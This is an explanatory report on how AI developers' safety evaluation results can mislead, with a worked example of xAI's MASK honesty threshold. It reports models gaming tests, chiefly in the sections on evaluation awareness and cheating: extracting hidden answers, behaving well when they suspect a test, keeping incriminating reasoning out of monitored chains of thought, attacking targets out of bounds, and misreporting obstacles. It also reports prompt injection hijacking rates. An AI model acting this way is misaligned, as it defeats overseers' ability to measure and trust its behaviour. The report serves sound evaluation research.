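The number of attempts an attacker gets is also a setting. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an AI agent will follow them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attackers, allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that 8.5% of attacks on Astra would succeed at least once, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different sets of attacks, so the number of attempts probably explains only part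 of the gap between their results for Astra. Either figure is a fair description of Astra if the reader knows how many attempts it covers.

### What private testing did on a public leaderboard

Singh and colleagues also provide the best-documented case of choosing among versions. Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a score for each model, and AI companies advertise high rankings. The team sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and found that some developers were privately testing many unnamed variants and did not have to publish the scores of the ones they dropped. Meta tested 27 such variants before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for images, and Google tested ten.

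To see what a developer could gain, the team submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The team also ran a simulation, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

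LMArena replied that the simulation's numbers came from a spread the team had chosen arbitrarily. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release. It also said that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. On favouritism, it said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many as the site had room for.

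Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. LMArena is right that the simulation cannot show how large the effect was. But LMArena does not answer the main criticism by pointing to overlapping intervals, because a developer who submits several variants and keeps the best is exploiting noise. The intervals for the identical copies ran about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high until new votes corrected it.

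Chatbot Arena ranks models by how much people like their answers, so the episode shows how selection works but not how often developers select on safety scores. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. A safety team can apply much the same remedy by choosing a version with one set of test items and reporting its score on another.

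Developers can reasonably choose the best of several versions. LMArena argues that private testing helps them find their best models, and when versions really do differ in safety, a developer should release the safest. But the score used to choose a version tends to overstate its safety, because the version may have scored highest partly by luck. Selecting the highest score can also be a precaution, as when Anthropic reported its snapshots' highest scores on dangerous biology. A reader also needs to know how many versions the developer tested, which is hard to learn if the other results are unpublished.

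### Changing the grader or the items

A grader's mistakes become part of the score. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful. One grader catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, so the measured failure rate is about 5.5%. Another catches 70% and never flags a safe answer, so the measured rate is 3.5%. A developer with a 5% threshold could go from failing to passing by switching from the first grader to the second, without any change in the model's answers. An evaluator can detect this by running both graders on the same answers and having people check a sample of the ones the graders disagree on.

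A well-justified change to a scoring rule can still reverse a comparison. HealthBench, a test of health conversations, gives points for each useful thing an answer contains, so longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI therefore deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, before the adjustment (55.6 to 58.4) and higher after it (57.0 to 56.5). OpenAI publishes both versions, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge how much the result depends on length.

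Changing a benchmark's items can make a new model look safer than an old one when it isn't. OpenAI built many of its current safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, because newer models had largely saturated its earlier tests. This makes the tests harder, but it also puts the old models at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally safe models each fail any given prompt 5% of the time at random. If a developer collects 50 prompts that the old model failed, the new model will fail only about two or three of them and look far safer. Rerunning the old model on those prompts removes the apparent improvement, because it would also fail only about two or three.

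A rerun does not help if the prompts target a lasting weakness of the old model. OpenAI acknowledges this problem with its fixed jailbreak test, where it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less often because attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Its other jailbreak test is a fairer comparison because the attackers converse with each model and adjust their strategy to its answers. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test, which is stronger evidence that its defences improved.

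After Astra's release, OpenAI kept a public log of changes to the system card. It corrected Astra's HealthBench results after finding a misconfiguration, updated some alignment tests, and published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. It had also increased the number of categories of misbehaviour it tracks in coding work from six to 11, which would tend to make a new model look worse. These look like honest corrections and improvements, but they mean that readers cannot compare a figure in one system card with a figure in the next, as OpenAI itself warns. Such changes matter more when a release threshold depends on the test, as with xAI's changes to MASK, the honesty benchmark xAI uses to set its numerical limit for dishonesty.

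### Placing the threshold where the model already passes

If a model fails 4.6% of a test's items, it passes with a threshold of 5% but not with one of 4%. A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the result can get whichever outcome it wants, even if the score is accurate, the test is good and the grader is competent. Repeating the test will not reveal this, so a reader has to look in the documents for the date the developer set the threshold, and for a reason that would have led to the same number whatever the model scored. For example, Anthropic based one of its thresholds on human experts' average score on the virology questions. It also helps to check whether any of the developer's models has ever failed.

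A threshold can also become outdated without anyone changing it. As models improve, every new model comes to pass a limit that once separated safe models from unsafe ones. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. If either test had been a condition for release, new models would have kept passing it even though the results no longer provided any information.

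How far a measured failure rate falls below the limit also matters. On 1,000 items, a measured rate of 4.9% is compatible with a true rate above 6%. To be 95% confident, the usual statistical standard, that the true rate is under 5%, a developer needs to measure 3.8% or less. That assumes a single run. If a developer tests ten equally safe versions that all have a true failure rate of 5%, there is about a one in three chance of measuring 3.8% or less on at least one of them.

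### When the model recognises the test

A developer can avoid all of these problems and still get a misleading score if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. A model may do this when it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness that became prominent in 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that, according to its system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised Anthropic's tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also examined evaluation awareness in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

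To check whether a model is gaming a test, developers mostly read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read this reasoning and flag two things. The first is metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. For example, a model might wonder whether a task is deliberately impossible and then carry on as usual. The second is oversight gaming, in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is meant to show. If it leaves a forbidden file alone because it suspects a trap, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. OpenAI cautions that the monitor can only interpret the written reasoning and cannot prove what caused the behaviour.

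The rate depends heavily on the test:

| Model | Test | Share of runs with awareness in the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception and sabotage scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same scenarios, very high effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same scenarios, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replays of its employees' coding tasks | 2.8% |
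| GPT-6 Astra | The same replays | 9.6% |

Awareness is increasing in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's November system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model expressed significantly more awareness in words than earlier models did.

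These counts can be wrong in either direction. Comments about being in a test were about 30% more common in Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrases them, not to a large change in how it reasons about tests. An undercount is the greater danger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anthropic has therefore also begun to search the model's internal activations for signs of unspoken awareness and study what happens when those signals are suppressed, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. If a model behaves worse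 when it no longer recognises the test, its original score made it look safer than it is.

A simple model shows how much awareness could matter. Assume the worst case, in which the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If a is the share of runs in which it does so, then:

failure rate when unaware = measured failure rate/(1 − a)

In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognised half of the runs as tests and behaved well in those, its failure rate in the other half would be 0.34%. If it recognised 99% of them without saying so, the rate in the rest would be 17%. After three days of testing, Apollo concluded that, with this much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI similarly writes that tests with metagaming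 can be treated like contaminated tests, which the model saw in training.

This affects the safety result that OpenAI put in Astra's launch announcement. OpenAI gave models hacking problems that were very difficult or impossible and planted a tempting shortcut outside the authorised target. It designed the test after earlier models misbehaved on similar problems in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. However, OpenAI found far more metagaming in this test than in its replays of ordinary work. Astra's metagaming seems to have been mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's was also about the trap. Astra is therefore less likely to have behaved well only because it spotted the trap, though it may have suspected one without saying so. OpenAI adds that a result of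 zero on two planted services does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a bad result less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But a model that believes it is in a test can still do harm, because it may be wrong. The institute notes that models from other developers have mistaken parts of a real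 environment for a simulation before acting out of bounds.

The most promising check is to make the test resemble real use as closely as possible. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model write that turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the drop was 57%, so test awareness that the models put into words does not explain the improvement. To test the replays' realism, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of runs, one real and one replayed, and asked which was real. The judge picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. This is much better evidence than a contrived scenario, but it covers only OpenAI's own staff at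 work, and OpenAI says that it is not a direct measure of safety among outside users.

### When the model cheats on the test

Some models raise their scores by breaking the rules of the test. METR (2026) found this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR measures a model's time horizon, roughly the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

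The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

None of the three treatments is clearly right, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A high score on this test is a warning sign, since very capable models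 could automate AI research, so the standard method of counting cheating as failure gives the most reassuring figure.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may be sound, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures because the independent test had failed. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

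METR was somewhat reassured because the cheating was fairly obvious, and because OpenAI's monitoring had caught related incidents inside the company, which OpenAI had shared. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous behaviour too. By the same reasoning, METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

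## A worked example from xAI's honesty threshold

In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, set a rule that it would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in a public honesty test. Within eleven months, the lying rate xAI reported for its newest model fell from 43% to 0.67%. In that time xAI also changed the test twice and dropped the limit from its published policy. Its documents contain enough detail to work out which figures are comparable, but not how much more honest the models became.

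### How MASK measures lying

The test is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark*. It compares a model's statements under pressure to lie with those it makes without that pressure, so a model with very little knowledge can still get a perfect score.

Each item is built around a proposition with a checkable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The tester first sends a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to state something false. Separately, the tester asks the model for the same fact in neutral terms three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them. The dishonesty rate is:

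dishonesty rate = questions on which the model contradicts its own consistent belief/all questions

Evasive answers and answers from a model with no consistent belief do not count as lies. A model that dodged every question would therefore score 0%, and a model can score below 50% without being honest most of the time. None of the leading models in the original study was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

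MASK has some strengths. Across 27 models, honesty had a correlation of −59.9% with training compute, so a developer could not improve its score simply by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of the questions and held back 500 to detect models that had overfitted to the public ones. The automated results matched their hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples. Of the ten models whose rates they list, xAI's Grok 2 had the highest, at 63%.

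### The first results under the limit

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, set the limit of 1 in 2 on MASK as its criterion for the risk of losing control of a model, alongside the limit on restricted biology and chemistry queries. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which carries the same date although Grok 4 had come out the month before, gives a dishonesty rate of 43%. xAI did not explain why it chose 50%. It may have placed the limit where its current model already passed, or it may simply have finished both documents together. Grok 2 would have failed.

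The next model, a coding model, did fail. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days later, reports a rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway, explaining that it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant and that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". The framework had no exception for coding models. It did have a clause under which the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by one benchmark, but xAI did not invoke it in the card. Exempting a coding model from a rule about loss of control is also odd, because such a model can run programs and change files.

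xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September. This model scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, and xAI released both modes. The company also tried adding a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user, which cut the rates to 21% and 54%. The deployed model did not have this instruction, although xAI had written in its framework that it tells its models not to deceive. Grok 4's 43%, by contrast, came with an honesty instruction in place. Much of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from their standing instructions.

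### A pass within the margin of error

In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave rates of 49% with reasoning and 46% without. Both are below the limit, but the first is so close to it that sampling error matters. xAI used 1,000 questions. If they are independent:

standard error = √(0.49 × 0.51/1,000) ≈ 0.016

95% interval = 0.49 ± 1.96 × 0.016 ≈ 0.46 to 0.52

The interval includes the 50% threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 50%, xAI would have needed to measure about 47% or less, which it did only for the version without reasoning.

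The judge model's mistakes could matter more than sampling error. When the dishonesty rate is near 50%, they would largely cancel out if the judge labeled honest answers as lies about as often as it missed lies. If it mostly missed lies, the measured rate would be too low.

xAI wrote that training Grok 4.1 to be honest had lowered its rate of lying. It gave no figure for a version without that training, and the same table shows Grok 4 at 43%. The six-point rise to 49% is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The three-point rise to 46% could be.

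### Two changes to the test

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports a rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK. xAI did not say what it had modified. It put the result next to Grok 4's 43% and concluded that the new model was significantly more honest. Unless xAI reran Grok 4 on the modified test and got the same 43%, this compares results from two different tests. The 27% is believable in itself, since one added instruction had brought Grok 4 Fast down to 21% on the original test.

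The larger change came in July. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, a version that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. xAI described the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Because 0.67% of 1,000 is not a whole number of answers, the number of questions may have changed too, or xAI may have averaged several runs.

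xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared on August 12. Five days later xAI revised it, correcting several results, including the one for MASK. The revised rate is 1.90%. (Grok 4.6 is no longer the newest model, as Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* also lists a Grok 4.7.)

| Date of card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Test | Below 50%? | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | MASK | Yes | Other MASK rows, allowing for different instructions |
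| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK | No | Other MASK rows, with the same caution |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with/without reasoning | 47%/63% | MASK | Yes/No | Other MASK rows, with the same caution |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with/without reasoning | 49%/46% | MASK | Yes/Yes | Other MASK rows, with the same caution |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% | "Modified version" | Not the same test | Nothing else here |
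| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | Not the same test | Grok 4.6 |
| August 2026 (revised) | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | Not the same test | Grok 4.5 |

Across Grok 4, 4.1, 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6, the rate fell only when the test changed. The test stayed the same from Grok 4 to 4.1 and from Grok 4.5 to 4.6, and the rate rose both times. The rise from Grok 4.5 to 4.6 would be hard to attribute to chance if xAI used 1,000 questions, but not if it used 300. The smaller models provide one counterexample, since Grok 4.1 without reasoning did much better on the original test than Grok 4 Fast without reasoning.

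### What got worse in the meantime

xAI had set no numerical limit for several other safety tests, and some of those results moved the other way. The table gives the main ones. Where Grok 4.1 has two figures, the first is with reasoning.

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: how far a user's wrong suggestion changes the model's answers | 7% | 19%/23% | 4% |
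| AgentHarm: malicious tasks that the model carries out as an agent | 14% | 14%/4% | 30% |
| AgentDojo: successful attempts to hijack the model with planted instructions | 2% | 5%/1% | 33% |
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0% (English only) | 7%/5% | 0% |

Grok 4.1 stayed under the honesty limit while its sycophancy score roughly tripled. Grok 4.20 had a much better honesty figure and was less sycophantic than Grok 4, but it carried out about twice as many malicious tasks, and attackers hijacked it far more often. Better instruction-following may explain both the gain in honesty and the increase in misuse. xAI gave it as a possible reason for the honesty gain and blamed it for the model's greater willingness to obey system prompts that encourage misuse. In xAI's own audit, the violation rate with such prompts was 32% for Grok 4.20 and 16% for Grok 4. The honesty score alone does not show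 this increase. The model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 do not include AgentHarm or AgentDojo.

The last row of the table includes a correction. The Grok 4 card described a refusal test of several thousand requests in six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that an error in the settings had limited the earlier results to the English prompts. It disclosed the mistake, reported results for all six languages and warned readers not to compare them directly with the old ones. The correction made the new model look worse than its predecessor, so it is poor evidence for gaming. But for about three months, the public had a near-perfect refusal score that covered only one of the six languages.

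The limit of 1 in 20 on biology and chemistry queries is harder to check because xAI did not say whether it covered only direct requests or also attempts to bypass the safeguards. xAI reported that Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry ones. When the requests included a prompt injection, the filter missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry ones. The model itself may refuse some of the requests the filter misses, so it may answer a smaller share than these figures, but whether Grok 4.1 met the limit could still depend on which kind of request counts.

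### How the release rule changed

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the August document on December 30, kept both numerical limits word for word. It added a statement that the framework complies with California's law on frontier AI and a short description of reviews before deployment, in which staff assess benchmark results and how well the safeguards work. It also kept the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark result. Grok 4.20 came out while this version was the latest, so the MASK limit still applied when xAI first modified the test.

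The limits were gone by June 30, 2026, when xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect. The framework does not mention MASK or publish a number for either risk. xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. It uses evidence such as "human expert red-teaming" to help decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. Earlier versions mentioned red teams, but not as evidence for deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold.

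A clear advantage of the new rule is that reviewers can weigh all the evidence, whereas under the old one a model with a MASK score of 49% could pass however badly it did on AgentDojo. But under the old rule, anyone could compare Grok Code Fast 1's score of 71.9% with the 50% threshold and see that it had failed, which outsiders cannot do when the threshold is unpublished.

### Whether the limit was worth having

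Even a much stricter limit on MASK would have been weak protection against losing control of a model. The main fear is of a model that pursues its own goals and conceals them, but MASK mostly tests whether a model will say something false because the person writing the prompt wants it to. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of pressure prompt. In one, the tester asks for disinformation. In another, the tester asks the model to continue an unfinished draft that contains falsehoods. A model that complies is too obedient, which is a real fault but very different from scheming against its developer.

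Evaluation awareness, a difficulty xAI acknowledged in its first framework, further weakens the test, because a model hiding its goals would have good reason to look honest. The limit was also lenient, since a model could lie in 499 of 1,000 cases, evade the other 501 and still pass.

MASK does measure something that matters to users, since a business could instruct a chatbot to mislead its customers. A MASK threshold would have made more sense as a limit on that kind of harm, set well below 50%.

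### The case for the new grading

Researchers at Google DeepMind had raised the problem of role-play before xAI introduced MASK-Rectified. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK item that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There may have been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. MASK's rules count this as a lie, but the researchers doubt that the model believed it was in the situation at all.

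Smith and colleagues then asked four Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's system prompts in real use. Three of the four found most sets of MASK prompts much less plausible than a comparison set from real users. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person behind a prompt, it very often named an AI researcher for MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. The researchers caution that the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

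MASK tried to avoid this by leaving out obvious role-play and silly examples. It also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that took the model out of its role and asked whether it had told the truth. The model's replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. That supports the claim that the model knew its statements were false, but it does not show whether the model was trying to deceive anyone, because an actor asked the same question after a play would also say their lines were untrue.

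xAI therefore has a good argument for separating role-play from lying, but its way of doing so creates two new problems. A company could give a sales chatbot a persona and tell it to deny that a product has a fault. The customer would not know that the chatbot had been told to play a part. A model could also improve its score by getting better at spotting artificial scenarios, without becoming more honest with real people.

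The second problem is worse if role-play answers stay in the total. Suppose a model role-plays on 900 of 1,000 questions and lies on seven of the other 100. It lies on 0.7% of all questions but on 7% of those that tested its honesty. Publishing the number of role-play answers would let readers calculate both rates.

### Gaming or honest correction

The evidence is mixed. Some of it suggests that xAI was making an honest correction. Outside researchers had criticised the old grading, and xAI gave the new version a different name, explained the change in a footnote, and published Grok 4.6's result although it was worse than Grok 4.5's. Also, by the time MASK-Rectified appeared, the published framework no longer had a limit that the new grading could help a model pass.

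However, both changes came after a model had scored 49% against a limit of 50%, and both came with much lower rates. xAI did not explain the first change and compared the result with a figure from the old test. But it had released models that failed, which suggests that the limit put little pressure on its decisions. This weakens the case that xAI gamed the test to get models released, though a company may still want a good score for its reputation.

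Real improvement is a third possibility. xAI says it penalised harmful tendencies, such as deception, when it trained Grok 4.20. The experiment with Grok 4 Fast also shows that large reductions were possible on the original test. But a fall to below 1% is much larger than any xAI reported with the original grading. Since models seem to find so many MASK scenarios unconvincing, the new treatment of role-play probably accounts for much of the fall.

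xAI could find out how much by grading the same model's answers both ways. Let x be Grok 4.1's rate, with reasoning, under the new grading. The fall from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.5 then splits into two parts:

49% − 0.67% = (49% − x) + (x − 0.67%)

The first part is the effect of the grading and the second is the difference between the models. If x were 2%, the grading would account for 47 of the 48 points. If x were 40%, the grading would account for only nine, and Grok 4.5 would be far more honest than its predecessor. Both models would need the same questions and comparable instructions. Grading Grok 4.5's answers by the old rules as well would show whether the change in grading affects the two models equally. xAI's cards include none of these results, though the test would take little work if the company has kept the answers.

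## Checking which results were published

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores if it publishes only some of them. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and the developer runs 20 independent tests on both. By luck, the new model will score better on about ten of them. If the developer publishes only those ten, the new model will seem to have improved on every test. If the developer had named ten tests in advance and published every result, the chance of ten improvements would have been (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Readers rarely learn how many tests a developer ran, but they can often work out which results to expect and check whether any are missing.

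### How to compare two system cards

A reader can list the expected tests from the developer's previous system card, from rivals' cards for comparable models, and from the developer's own policy and promises. It helps to do this before opening the new card, because a long document can look complete when it isn't. The previous card is usually the best guide, since the developer has already shown that it can run those tests. Each test on the list then gets a mark:

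| Mark | Meaning | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The new card gives a result for the same test | Are the settings the same? |
| Changed | The items, grader or name differ | Did the developer run the old model on the new test? |
| Missing | The new card gives no result | Did the developer give a reason? |
| Run on another version | The result comes from a different snapshot, product or set of safeguards | Why should it hold for the released version? |

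Readers can find tests that a developer has never reported by checking its rivals' system cards. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack a lot of what Anthropic's contain. In cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic lists ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives results for ExploitBench (100%) and ExploitGym (42.4%), both without production safeguards. A reader would therefore look for OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 in OpenAI's system card, though a company may not have access to a test that a rival built.

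Promises to publish are easier to check. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would describe its safety, security and alignment testing in a system card at launch, and it published the card on release day.

### OpenAI's cards in autumn 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3. On October 7 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to two other models in the GPT-6 family. Judging by the section headings, which range from harmful requests to deception of users, 11 of the 15 tests in the Astra card appear again in October. The table shows the other four and one test that appears only in October.

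| Test in the Astra card | In the October update | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to a model that acts as an agent | No section | Missing |
| A fixed set of jailbreak prompts | No section of its own, but possibly part of the general jailbreak section | Missing or merged |
| A planted shortcut in very hard hacking problems | No section | Missing |
| Deception in coding tasks | A test called "Blocker Deception" in its place | Changed |
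| None | MentalHealthBench | New |

The hacking test matters most here because OpenAI featured Astra's perfect result in its launch announcement. Less capable models can attempt the test, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol had taken it. OpenAI could plausibly have omitted the results for an innocent reason. It covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix added to the Astra card on September 22, and may have seen no need to repeat every test for an update. The next step is to check the appendix.

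OpenAI was still using the hacking test. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26 for GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on both that test and harmful requests to agents. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was hiding a general weakness, but it does not show how the updated Sol and Luna would have scored.

The new deception test also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). OpenAI published unflattering results as well. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

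OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The GPT-6.2 card has a section on each. A section can still omit an individual test, so a reader would also need to check each section for missing tests.

Comparisons with older models also need care. OpenAI notes that the Astra card's figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. If OpenAI has improved GPT-5.6 Sol since its July launch, the card will understate the progress made since then.

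### How often safety results are missing

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted which common benchmarks developers reported for seven well-known models. One table covers nine capability benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified. The other covers nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, including HarmBench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Adding up the ticks gives these totals:

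| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety and responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

This count includes only shared benchmarks, so a developer that reported 50 safety tests of its own design would score zero in the last column. Stanford HAI points out that the companies run internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

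The empty row for Grok 4.1 is suspicious. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found results in the Grok 4 model card for three of the nine safety benchmarks: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, Cybench and MakeMeSay. Either xAI stopped reporting all three within a few months or the Stanford team missed the results. A reader should check the model card before treating a blank in someone else's table as a missing result.

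The institute asked a broader question, which was whether eight companies had reported any tests in each of four areas of serious risk. Its summary, based on models from 2025, gives a much higher total:

| Area | Companies reporting tests (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 |
| Scheming and misalignment | 4 |
| Automated AI research | 3 |
| Total | 17 of 32 (53%) |

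Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported tests in all four areas, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported none in any. Even the 53% figure depends on a lenient count, which includes Meta's brief statement that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with such weapons. Meta gave no details of its method. The institute also recorded that four of the eight companies ran their final safety tests on the version they released.

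Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on the website Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. They found model cards for 498 and safety-specific content in 376. Some of that content was only a warning, not based on any test, that the model may produce harmful material. More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation.

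### Models released without a card of their own

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI did not respond when asked whether one existed. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and being open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their cards.

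xAI published a card about six weeks after the release, with results on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had run at least some dangerous-capability tests by July, and the public simply could not see the results.

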